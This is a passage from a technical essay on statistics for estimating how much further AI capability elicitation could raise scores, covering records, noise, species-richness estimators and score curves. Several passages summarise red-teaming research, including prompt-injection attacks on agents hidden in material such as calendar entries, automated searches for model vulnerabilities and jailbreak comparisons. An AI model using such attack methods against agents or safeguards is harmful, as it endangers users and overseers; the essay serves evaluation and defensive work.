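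Glick reports that a random sequence of 100 values has less than a 5% chance of containing ten or more records, and statisticians have long used such counts to test whether a series is random. A dozen records in 100 elicitation attempts is therefore good evidence that the work achieved more than repeated sampling would have, but an ordinary number of records is weak evidence of anything.

The top row could describe an evaluator who tries the best ideas first, so that later ones tend to be worse. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, prove that a steady downward trend produces only finitely many records unless the scores have an extremely heavy upper tail, which percentages can't have. The discovery curve then has a real ceiling, but it exists because the evaluator ran short of good ideas, and another evaluator with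 a fresh list might set new records.

Attempts can also build on one another. A crude model of this is a random walk, in which each score is the previous one plus a random step that is equally likely to be up or down. Records are then more common, at about 11 in 100 steps, and their number grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The 2021 paper on integrated random walks notes that the distribution of the count is the same for every continuous, symmetric distribution of steps. A walk with steps of a tenth of a point therefore produces as many records, on average, as one with steps of ten points. Learning from earlier attempts changes how many records to expect, but the count may still not indicate the size of the gains.

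### Records that are only noise

Scores vary between attempts even when the method stays the same. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The standard error of its score on one run is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or about seven points. If the evaluator runs the same setup twice, the second score will be at least three points higher about 36% of the time, so a three-point record may well be due to chance.

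Scores vary most from run to run when the model has an even chance of solving every task. A model that always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves another 40 and has an even chance on the remaining 20 also averages 50, but its score varies less. The standard error of the difference between two scores falls to 3.2 points, and a rise of three points or more still occurs by chance about 21% of the time.

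The best of many noisy scores is also biased upwards, because the highest score usually comes from a lucky run. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the coin-toss example, the best of ten runs averages nearly 58 and the best of 100 averages between 62 and 63, though the model's true rate stays at 50.

A lucky record can also hide real progress. If the model scores 58 by luck and the evaluator then finds a method that raises its true rate from 50 to 55, the first run with that method has only about a 24% chance of setting a record, so the analyst would probably count the lucky score as a discovery and miss the real improvement.

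Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how misleading this can be in a process much like automated elicitation. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test items, so every adoption set a new best score. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 items that the loop never used for selection.

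In the main study, the final score on the selection items exceeded the held-out score by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. In another experiment, the loops started from an instruction that was already good. When they selected on 16 items, their logs showed average gains of 12.5 points on sorting questions by type and 14.1 points on sorting bank customers' queries. On the held-out items, the score fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not rise on the second. An analyst working from the logs would have counted a series of discoveries even though the loops had made no progress.

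Sixteen items is a very small test, but larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The leaderboard had 173 entries, and two tied for first at 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller random samples of the tasks, reranked the entries on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that luck had inflated the leading score by 0.9 points.

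During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, with a median rise of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. That doesn't make those seven false, since the estimate applies to the leaders at the time of the snapshot and not to each earlier step. Nor does it mean the year's progress was an illusion. If the 173 entries had arrived in random order, one would expect about six records in the leaderboard's whole history, so 13 in a single year points to a real upward trend. The trend is much more certain than any one of the discoveries in it. (The entries also include many different models, whereas elicitation works on one.)

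### Repeat runs and fresh tasks

The obvious remedy is to run each setup several times and compare averages. In the coin-toss example, ten runs of each setup cut the standard error of the difference from about seven points to 2.2. This takes ten times as many runs, but an evaluator can avoid most of the extra ones by repeating only the attempts that appear to set a record, along with the previous best. The repeats should replace the original lucky score, because averaging them with it would leave some of the bias.

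Comparing the old and new setups task by task also helps, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise due to the choice of questions and the noise in the model's answers. For a test of 164 questions and a model that scores 50%, the ordinary standard error is about four percentage points. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated runs reduces it to one or two.

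Repeated runs don't make a small test larger, however. Ten runs on 100 tasks give 1,000 results, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about how the model would do on similar tasks. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work by Miller showing that standard errors that account for this can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is 50% too small, a record that appears to be two standard errors above the old best is only one standard error above it.

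Scoring on fresh tasks corrects for the luck that comes from reusing the same items. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used to select anything. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget, and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many gains an evaluator would hope to detect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate version for the end of a search. They freeze a shortlist of setups, repeatedly split a separate pool of tasks in two, and use one part to choose a setup and the other to score it.

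### Setting a minimum size

An easier remedy is to ignore small rises, as Blum and Hardt proposed for machine learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). Under their rule, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a statistically significant margin, so competitors can't climb by exploiting small fluctuations. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) simplifies the rule. It rounds the best score to a fixed step, such as one point, and updates it only when the rounded value rises.

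The minimum rise that counts as a discovery may have to be uncomfortably large. In the coin-toss example, if each setup is run once, the minimum must be about 12 points to keep the chance of a false rise between two identical setups below 5%. Averaging ten runs of each setup reduces the minimum to about four points. Even then, the evaluator will make many comparisons, and some will exceed the minimum by luck.

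An analyst also has to decide which earlier score a new one must beat by the minimum margin. Park and Krug (2016), in *δ-exceedance records and random adaptive walks*, distinguish a margin over the highest score so far from a margin over the last score that counted as a record. Suppose the scores run 40, 42, 44, 46 and the minimum margin is five points. Measuring from the highest score so far gives no discoveries after the first attempt, because each rise is only two points, but measuring from the last counted record makes 46 a discovery, because it is six points above 40. The Ladder uses the second method, which makes more sense for elicitation because small gains can add up to a discovery.

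A minimum does more than filter out noise. Park and Krug point out that it destroys the result that the number of records is the same for every distribution, since how often a score beats the old best by five points depends on how far the upper tail extends. For the Gumbel distribution with no trend, Gouet and colleagues give the chance that attempt n counts as

pₙ = 1 / ((n − 1)e^δ + 1)

where δ is the minimum divided by the scale of the scatter, and the margin is over the highest score so far. With a standard deviation of five points and a minimum of five points, the expected number of discoveries in 100 attempts falls from 5.2 to 2.3, including the first attempt. The count now carries some information about how high the scores might go, which is an advantage over counting every record.

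It also depends on details of the distribution that no evaluator is likely to know. Under the condition that Gouet and colleagues derive, a Gumbel distribution produces infinitely many such records and a normal distribution only finitely many, however small the minimum. The two curves look much alike over the range that 100 attempts would cover. On a percentage scale the total is always finite. If the first score is 40 and each discovery must add at least five points, there can be at most 12 more. But this limit comes from the scale and would be the same for a model that could never score above 45.

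The main drawback of requiring a minimum rise is that it hides small gains that may add up. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 real improvements of one point each and measures them precisely. Counting every record gives 20 discoveries. A five-point minimum gives four if each rise is measured from the last counted record and none if it is measured from the highest score so far, though the model has gained 20 points in each case. A small rise might also cross a danger level set in a safety policy.

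Hu and Tang's loops show this drawback in practice. When Hu and Tang required a rewrite to pass a standard significance test before the loop adopted it, the loops missed most of the available gain on the question-sorting task. Their final scores were below those of the simple keep-if-better loops, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 points with the larger one.

Their theory suggests how large a minimum should be when somebody is deciding whether to adopt a change. If the measurement errors are independent and the true effects of the proposed changes follow a bell curve, the best threshold for a single decision is

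τ = −μe²/s²

where μ is the average true effect of a change, s is the spread of the true effects and e is the standard error of a measured gain. If the average change does one point of harm, the spread is three points and the standard error is five, the threshold is about 2.8 points. If the changes hardly differ from one another and the spread is only one point, the threshold becomes 25. An evaluator would need a separate pilot study to learn these quantities, and thresholds that Hu and Tang calibrated this way didn't improve the loops' final results.

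The evaluator has to fix the minimum rise that counts as a discovery before the scores come in. Changing the minimum changes both the count and the fitted total, so someone who has already seen the log can set it just above the last few rises and make discoveries appear to have stopped.

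## Counting each new family of technique as a discovery

A rise in the score shows that something worked, but doesn't show what it was. A software tester who saw 15 crashes would look for the fault behind them and count the fault, not the crashes. In elicitation, the closest equivalent to a fault is a technique family, since one new kind of method can raise scores on many tasks at once.

Counting families also suits the basic reliability models better, since they assume separate, independent events. If web search unlocks 15 tasks and an analyst counts each task as a discovery, the record shows a burst of 15 discoveries that all came from one idea.

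The main attraction of counting families, though, is that evaluators often worry most about missing a kind of method they haven't tried. Without ChatGPT Agent, which had web search, Epoch AI's pooled FrontierMath total would have been 14 problems lower. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents for weakness to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a calendar entry. Three existing kinds of automated attack succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests, although they could do well against older models. A new method, which first maps how information moves through the agent and then chooses what to attack, succeeded in 16% to 54% of tests. An evaluator who had only the first three might have concluded that the agents had almost no weakness to prompt injection.

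*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this in a search for ways to make GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, misbehave. Over 20 hours, the older methods found vulnerabilities early and then levelled off, apparently because they had used up the families of prompt they could reach. With equal budgets, the best older method found 23 vulnerabilities and the new one found 47. A curve fitted to the older method's plateau would probably have estimated the total number of vulnerabilities at not far above 23.

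### Families as species

Unlike tasks, which are all listed in a test file, technique families have no complete list. Ecologists face the same difficulty with insect species in a rainforest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. It treats each input as a captured insect and the program behavior it triggers as the insect's species. The method relies on rare species, because if many species have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up yet.

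Suppose n trials have revealed S species, of which f₁ appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial reveals a new species is

f₁/n

The reason is that any of the n trials could have come last. If it had, it would have revealed a new species only if that species appeared in no other trial, which is true of f₁ of the n trials.

The Chao1 estimate of the total number of species is

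S + f₁²/(2f₂)

If species i turns up λᵢ times on average in n trials, following a Poisson distribution, the expected numbers of species that appear never, once and twice are Σe^(−λᵢ), Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second is at most the first times twice the third. The expected number of unseen species is therefore at least f₁²/(2f₂), with f₁ and f₂ at their expected values. This bound is exact only if every species is equally common, as Jelinski and Moranda assumed of faults. Otherwise Chao1 gives a minimum, which holds only on average. If f₂ is zero, Chao1's second term, f₁²/(2f₂), is undefined, and Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replaces it with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.

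Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The species were paths, or routes through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million, which at the fuzzer's speed meant one new path every minute and a half. The Chao1 estimate of unseen paths was about 1,430, so the fuzzer had found about 78% of the estimated total. Twelve hours later, the number of paths found once had fallen to 95 and the number found twice to 42, which lowered the estimate of unseen paths to about 107.

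By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths. The 12-hour estimate of the total, about 6,370, was therefore some 1,000 too high, and the 24-hour estimate, about 5,200, was nearly 200 too low. Both estimates were still a better guide to progress than the time since the last discovery, which could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

The same counts produce a discovery curve. If f₀ is the estimated number of unseen species, the expected number of new ones in the next m trials is

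f₀[1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

The remainder shrinks by the same fraction with every trial, so this is a Goel–Okumoto curve that starts at trial n. Böhme notes that ecologists normally extrapolate no further than twice the original number of trials.

### Merging two families, or splitting one

Suppose an evaluator has 40 successful elicitation trials and sorts them into technique families. Six families appear three or more times, two appear twice and four appear once. One of those four is web search, and another is a folder of downloaded papers for the model to consult. One colleague argues that these two belong together because both give the model outside documents. Another thinks that one of the families that appeared twice is actually two methods.

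| Grouping | Families found | f₁ | f₂ | Chance next trial is new | Estimated unseen | Expected new in next 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 4 | 2 | 10% | 4 | 2.5 |
| Two once-only families merged | 11 | 2 | 3 | 5% | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| One twice-only family split | 13 | 6 | 1 | 15% | 18 | 5.1 |

Every row uses the same trials, and the number of families found hardly changes, but the estimated number of unseen families ranges from less than one to 18. Merging families lowers the estimate because it reduces f₁, which the formula squares, and raises f₂, which the formula divides by. Splitting them has the opposite effect. The forecasts for the next 40 trials vary less than the totals, though the largest is about eight times the smallest.

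Merging two common families would have left the estimate of unseen families at four. The estimate depends on how the evaluator classifies the rare families, which are also the hardest to classify because there are only one or two examples of each.

The choice of grouping could also affect when the evaluator stops. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, set out to test a proposed rule that estimates of the total become reliable once f₁ has fallen to the level of f₂. In the original grouping, f₁ is twice f₂, so under this rule the evaluator should keep going. After the merger, f₁ is below f₂, and the evaluator could take the estimate of 0.67 as reliable.

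Very fine grouping produces absurd totals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, took 98 different attack paths in 100 runs against the same computer system. Chao1 estimates about 2,300 unseen paths if two of those paths appeared twice, or about 4,700 if one appeared three times. An evaluator would learn little from either number about what *kinds* of attack remain, even if all the paths differ in some detail.

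### How many theorems does a model know?

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used the species approach to estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases nine language models could name. The models are old now, but the study shows how the definition of a category affects the estimate.

The researchers ask a model the same question many times, check the answers against outside sources, group different names for the same thing, count how often each item appears, and estimate how many items have yet to appear. For theorems, they asked for 20 names 30,000 times. They looked up the answers on Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and treated two names as one theorem if both led to the same page. For diseases, they asked for 50 names 3,000 times and grouped the answers by their identifiers in a medical catalogue.

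For the last step, Li and colleagues used a smoothed Good–Turing estimator. The unsmoothed version predicts that t times as many further queries will reveal tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − … new items, where f₃ is the number of items that appeared three times. That sum becomes very unstable when t is greater than one. Smoothing shrinks the later terms and drops those beyond a chosen point, so the researchers could set t at 100.

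They counted mathematical items in two ways. The narrow category required the word "theorem" in the name, while the broad one also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas, conjectures and several other kinds of result. For GPT-4o, the broad category raised the number of items found from 702 to 974 and the estimated total from 1,189 to 2,410, so the share of the estimated total already found fell from 0.59 to 0.40. For DeepSeek-V3, that share rose from 0.61 to 0.80.

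DeepSeek-V3 named 148 items in the narrow category and 162 in the broad one, yet its estimated total fell from 241 to 203. The true total can't fall, because every theorem in the narrow category also belongs to the broad one. The estimate also fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash on theorems, and for Mistral 7B when the researchers moved from diseases of particular body parts to all human diseases. Some of the change in the share seen must therefore be estimation error rather than a real effect of breadth.

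Li and colleagues checked their predictions by hiding between half and three quarters of the responses and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. Their predictions were close, but this tested extrapolation to at most three times the visible data, whereas the published totals rely on extrapolating to 100 times. Clearer instructions and requests for more names at once raised the number of theorems found and the estimated total, so the estimate depends on the prompt.

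In another experiment, the exact grouping mattered less. Models answered open-ended questions, such as what their dream job would be, and the researchers merged answers whose meanings were close enough. Across four definitions of "close enough", the share seen stayed between 20% and 25% for six of the nine models. An analyst who cares only about the share may therefore get a fairly stable answer even when the number of groups is uncertain.

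Techniques are likely to be harder to group than theorems, which have names and web pages. Li and colleagues point out that a complex proof may combine several techniques, and that machines generally have difficulty identifying which ones. Elicitation methods can be combined in the same way. Attanayake and colleagues describe a version of the species model in which one trial can reveal several species. Under that model, a trial with both web search and self-checking could count toward both families, but the analyst would still have to decide what the families are.

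### Crashes, bugs and attacks

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) measured how badly a grouping rule can miscount bugs. They collected about 57,000 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a small programming utility. A popular fuzzer had labelled all of them "unique" because each took a somewhat different route through the code. To find the true number of bugs, the researchers built 812 later versions of the program and ran every input on each one. If the same repair stopped two inputs from crashing the program, they counted those inputs as triggering the same bug.

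The repairs identified nine bugs. Another common rule groups crashes by stack hash, a fingerprint of the last few function calls before the crash. It gave 595 groups, far fewer than 57,000 but still about 66 times the number of bugs. One bug accounted for 362 of the fingerprints. The rule could also undercount, because about 16% of fingerprints belonged to more than one bug. One rare bug had no fingerprint of its own, so a tester who relied on fingerprints could have discarded it as a repeat.

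Counting crashes could also exaggerate the difference between tools. One fuzzer found far more "unique" crashes than another (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in the number of bugs was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Even with the repairs as a guide, Klees and colleagues say, what counts as a distinct bug is a subjective question with no easy answer.

Elicitation has no repairs that could show whether two methods are the same discovery. The nearest substitute might be to compare which tasks each method unlocks. If a folder of papers helps with the same tasks as web search, the two probably supply the same thing. But the tasks unlocked by a broad tool and a narrow one can overlap only partly, so this comparison would still require some judgement, though less.

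Researchers working on automated red-teaming, in which software looks for ways to make an AI system misbehave, have recently counted their findings in different units. He and colleagues count each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment as one vulnerability if at least one test succeeds, so the same method can count three times if it works in three environments. Their best setup found 96 combinations. Wei and colleagues sorted their 47 vulnerabilities into six categories fixed in advance and judged 12 to be novel attack patterns. Depending on the unit, their results could count as 47, 12 or six discoveries. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes similar variation in what red-teaming systems store for reuse, from individual prompts to strategies and whole attack families.

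Counting types of attack, rather than findings or individual attacks, can reverse a comparison between agents. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one elaborate agent produced 26 findings, of which five were real attacks, all of the same type. Three simple agents, given the same total time between them, produced seven findings and three real attacks, but the attacks were of two types.

Some comparisons between methods depend less on how failures are grouped. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) groups failures by how similar the tested system's internal activity was, using three cut-offs. Stricter cut-offs raised one method's count from 10,982 to 12,021, but it and a related method stayed well ahead of the older methods at all three. This is a limited test, because the rule merged only failures that began from the same input and ended in the same wrong output.

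### Ways to make the grouping less arbitrary

An evaluator can fix the categories before testing begins, as Wei and colleagues did, for the same reason as fixing a minimum rise in advance. It is better to fix a rule, such as "two methods belong together if they give the model the same new resource", than a list of families, because the evaluator can then add new families as the work goes on. A fixed list can't include a kind of method that nobody has thought of, which is the main thing this event definition is meant to catch.

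Two people can also classify the trials independently, but a high rate of agreement may hide a large difference in their estimates. If the coders in the constructed example disagree only about whether the folder of papers belongs with web search, they agree on 39 of 40 trials (97.5%), but one coder's labels imply four unseen families and the other's imply 0.67. The analyst should therefore calculate the estimate from each coder's labels and report how often they agreed.

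Reporting estimates at several levels of grouping shows how much they depend on the choice of level. For instance, an evaluator might count "tools" as one family, then count web search and a command line separately, then count each search engine separately. If the estimates lead to the same decision at every level, the choice matters little. This requires records that can be regrouped later. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of AI-written reports of software vulnerabilities, is a good model. It split reports that bundled several claims, linked every report to the vulnerability it described, and checked the finished list for missed merges and splits. One such check reduced 25 doubtful records to 19 distinct ones.

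Another option is a measure that gives rare types less weight. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) uses the Hill number of order 2, an "effective number" of defects:

B²/Σb²

Here b is the number of reports that one defect caused, the sum runs over all defects, and B is the total number of reports. If every defect causes the same number of reports, the result is simply the number of defects. Suppose the six common families in the constructed example appear 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 3 times. The effective number of families is then 7.3. It falls to 7.2 after the merger and stays at 7.3 after the split, so the argument about rare families hardly affects it. (Merging the two most common families would cut it to 4.4, so this measure is sensitive to different decisions.)

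He and colleagues report two such measures, Shannon entropy and the Gini–Simpson index. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two randomly chosen vulnerabilities belong to different categories. It depends mostly on the common categories, while Shannon entropy responds more to rare ones.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids choosing between merging and splitting by giving partial credit for partial overlap. It compares jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safety training, by the share of components they have in common. In elicitation, one method might use web search and a calculator, another might use both and add a second attempt, and a third might use only fine-tuning. The first two share two of the three components they use between them, so their overlap is 2/3, and neither overlaps with the third. With equal weights, the effective number of methods is 3²/(3 + 2 × 2/3), or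 about 2.1.

These measures describe the variety of what evaluators have found but don't estimate what is missing. They are stable partly because they give little weight to rare families. Someone worried about an untried kind of method needs the information from those rare families, so a diversity measure can accompany the Chao1 estimate but can't replace it.

### Evaluators don't pick techniques at random

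Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that trials are random draws from an unchanging population, but evaluators choose techniques deliberately, and their choices can determine the estimate. Suppose a team tries 12 families once each and all of them work. Then f₁ is 12 and f₂ is zero, so Chao1 estimates 66 unseen families. If the team then repeats each family once to confirm the result, f₁ falls to zero, f₂ rises to 12, and the estimate drops to zero. The repeats show that the 12 families work reliably, but they are no evidence that other families don't exist.

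Evaluators also learn from earlier trials, as modern fuzzers do. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's method predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had built on promising inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk when the search adapts. An engineer might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer than the estimate suggested. Elicitation techniques also often depend on one another, as program elements do according to slides from the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy.

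An evaluator could get closer to random draws by asking a language model to propose elicitation methods thousands of times with the same prompt, much as Li and colleagues asked for theorems. The evaluator would then test a random sample of the proposals and sort the successful ones into families. Good–Turing would give a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next successful proposal belongs to a new family. But Böhme points out that his estimates for a fuzzer cover only the inputs it can generate. Similarly, the estimate of unseen families would leave out any that the language model would never propose.

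## Modelling the score itself instead of counting

A count of tasks, records or technique families doesn't show how much each discovery raised the score. The hypothetical prompt that made a model check its work raised the score from 25 to 31, but it added no newly solved tasks and only one record, the same as a half-point rise would have. An evaluator who wants to know how far the score can rise might do better to fit a curve to the score itself. The curve's ceiling is in the same unit as the reported scores, and the curve includes gains in both reach and consistency. Small gains also add up without anyone having to decide which ones count or how to tell one discovery from another.

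### A score curve in practice

McFadyen and colleagues draw such curves for their benchmarks, with the tokens used per attempt on the horizontal axis. An attempt contributes nothing until it first reaches its best score, and contributes that score from then on. If attempt i has a best score of sᵢ and first reaches it after κᵢ tokens, its contribution after t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ, and 0 otherwise

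The score curve is the average of these contributions over all attempts. Suppose a model makes four attempts at pass-or-fail tasks. Three succeed, after one, three and eight million tokens, and the fourth fails. The curve rises to 25% at one million tokens, 50% at three million and 75% at eight million. On a pass-or-fail test, the curve is the number of successes so far divided by the total number of attempts, so it resembles a fault curve more than its smooth appearance suggests.

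The curve can't fall, because each attempt keeps its best score, but a real user may not get the best answer. In runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also tried crediting only the first or last answer. This lowered success rates on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with five models in four domains. Accuracy usually rose at first as the agents worked longer, then levelled off or fell, partly because the growing history of their work interfered with answers they had already got right. A curve built from best answers can therefore keep rising while the score a user would get falls.

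### Deciding whether a curve has flattened

McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has levelled off by its growth over the last doubling of tokens:

g = [y(T) − y(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y(T) is the score at the token limit T. Dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold rise in tokens. They treat growth of less than one percentage point per tenfold rise as a plateau, so a curve counts as flat if the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

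The table gives their results, along with a growth rate calculated from the gains and budgets they report.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold rise | Models whose curves flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | none of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | mixed |
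| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | mainly the 2 oldest of 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 5 of 6 without feedback, 4 of 6 with it |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | all 6 |
| Cybersecurity tasks | – | 50 million | – | – | none of 10 |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | – | 2 of 5 |

TerminalBench's score rose by only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by only about 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, its score was rising nearly as fast as FrontierMath's. AISI puts the improvement on its software tasks from one million to ten million tokens at about 25%.

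SWE-Bench Pro curves fall so close to the threshold that a single attempt can decide whether one counts as flat or still rising. Each curve covers one model under one feedback condition, with five attempts at each of 100 tasks. One success in the second half of the token budget adds 0.2 points, which counts as flat, while two add 0.4 points, which counts as still rising. This may be why Opus 4.5 passed the threshold only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. On FrontierMath, each curve has only 60 attempts, so one success in the second half of the budget implies growth of 5.5 points per tenfold rise in tokens. A curve there counts as flat only if no attempt succeeds in that half.

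Some curves may also have flattened because the attempts had stopped. To save tokens, the researchers ended an attempt once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. In the runs without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third of attempts used the whole budget.

Scores that plateau with one kind of effort can also still rise substantially with another. McFadyen and colleagues split the full token budget for a single attempt into ten shorter attempts and counted a task as solved if any succeeded. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, with the pass mark set at the median score, it rose from 50% to 78%, even though every HealthBench curve had flattened by 16,000 tokens. Some of that rise comes from the luck of taking the best of ten, but the researchers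 still regard a plateau as a property of their test procedure and not of the model.

### Growth with the logarithm of tokens

On its cyber tasks, AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens per attempt, so every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In symbols,

y = α + β log₂ t

where β is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points in 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points each. At that rate, the model would reach 100% after another 13 doublings, at about 410 billion tokens per attempt. If the price per token stayed at the level of AISI's 50-million-token runs, an attempt would cost roughly $80,000.

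Like the Musa–Okumoto curve, this one never levels off, so it rises until it reaches the top of the scale. The estimate of remaining capability is therefore always 100 minus the current score, and the data affect only how long the curve takes to reach 100.

This shape would arise if the tasks' minimum token budgets were spread evenly across doublings, with as many tasks needing 10 to 20 million tokens as 20 to 40 million. The slope would then depend on the choice of tasks as well as on the model.

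Researchers disagree about how long such growth lasts. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks of 32 and seven steps. It found no plateau, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. But *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined, although that number grew over time. McFadyen and colleagues saw both patterns in the 32-step attack, The Last Ones, where three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens and two had levelled off. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving at what looked like the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, stopped improving after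 it had completed most of the steps.

To estimate a ceiling below 100%, an analyst has to fit a curve that can level off, such as the Goel–Okumoto curve. As with faults, the estimate will be unstable until the gain per unit of effort has clearly begun to shrink.

### Reliability models without whole numbers

Software engineers already have models in which the number of faults varies continuously, and these might seem ready-made for scores. Yamada, Kimura and colleagues (1994), in *Software Reliability Measurement and Assessment with Stochastic Differential Equations*, extended the usual equation for average fault detection by adding random fluctuations. Kapur, Anand and colleagues (2009), in *Stochastic Differential Equation-Based Flexible Software Reliability Growth Model*, explain the reason: the detection rate depends on the testers' skill, effort and tools, which vary unpredictably. With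 N for the number of faults found and a for the total, the equation becomes

dN/dt = (b + σ × noise)(a − N)

and its solution is

N(t) = a[1 − e^(−bt − σW(t))]

Here σ sets the size of the fluctuations, and W(t) is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk that starts at zero and has variance t. With σ = 0, this is the Goel–Okumoto curve.

These models treat N as continuous because the count is large. One of Kapur and colleagues' data sets comes from a radar system in which testers removed 1,301 faults over 35 weeks. Each fault is less than 0.1% of the total, so a smooth line closely approximates the count. Every fault adds one, whether it shuts down the radar or is only a misspelt label. A dozen unequal score rises would not form a smooth line.

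Hameed and Asker (2026), in *A Stochastic Differential Equation-Based Software Reliability Growth Model with Inverse-Weibull Intensity*, object to treating the count itself as continuous. In the older model, a strong enough fluctuation can make N fall, although testers can't un-find a fault. Hameed and Asker apply the noise to the expected count m instead:

dm = b(t)(a − m)dt + σ(a − m)dW

The actual count is still a whole number and follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. In this version, the noise widens the range of possible outcomes but leaves their average on the ordinary curve.

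Hameed and Asker fitted their model to 22 weeks of bug reports for the Apache web server, which contained 96 distinct faults. The version with a detection rate that changes over time estimated 132.5 faults in total, while the versions with exponential and S-shaped curves estimated 155.8 and 104.2. That would leave about 37, 60 or 8 faults still to be found, depending on the curve. The first version, which they preferred, had about half the mean squared error of either alternative, but a model that doesn't count in whole numbers still requires choosing a curve.

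An analyst could apply the equation to elicitation by treating m as the score and a as its ceiling. Suppose the score is 40, the ceiling is 60, and b and σ are both 0.1 per round of work. The model then predicts a gain of about two points in the next round, give or take two. If the evaluator adds web search and the score jumps by 12 points, that gain is practically impossible under the model, because its paths never jump. The model's noise also shrinks to nothing as the score approaches the ceiling, whereas a score of 60 on a 100-task test can still vary by several points from run to run.

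The compound Poisson process, which Lyu mentions for faults that arrive in batches, would handle jumps better because each event can have its own size. However, someone still has to define what counts as an event.

### Which scale has equal steps

Suppose four rounds of elicitation give scores of 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75%. Each round halves the gap to 100, so a Goel–Okumoto curve that starts from the first score fits perfectly and leaves 1.25 points to gain. The analyst could also express the scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

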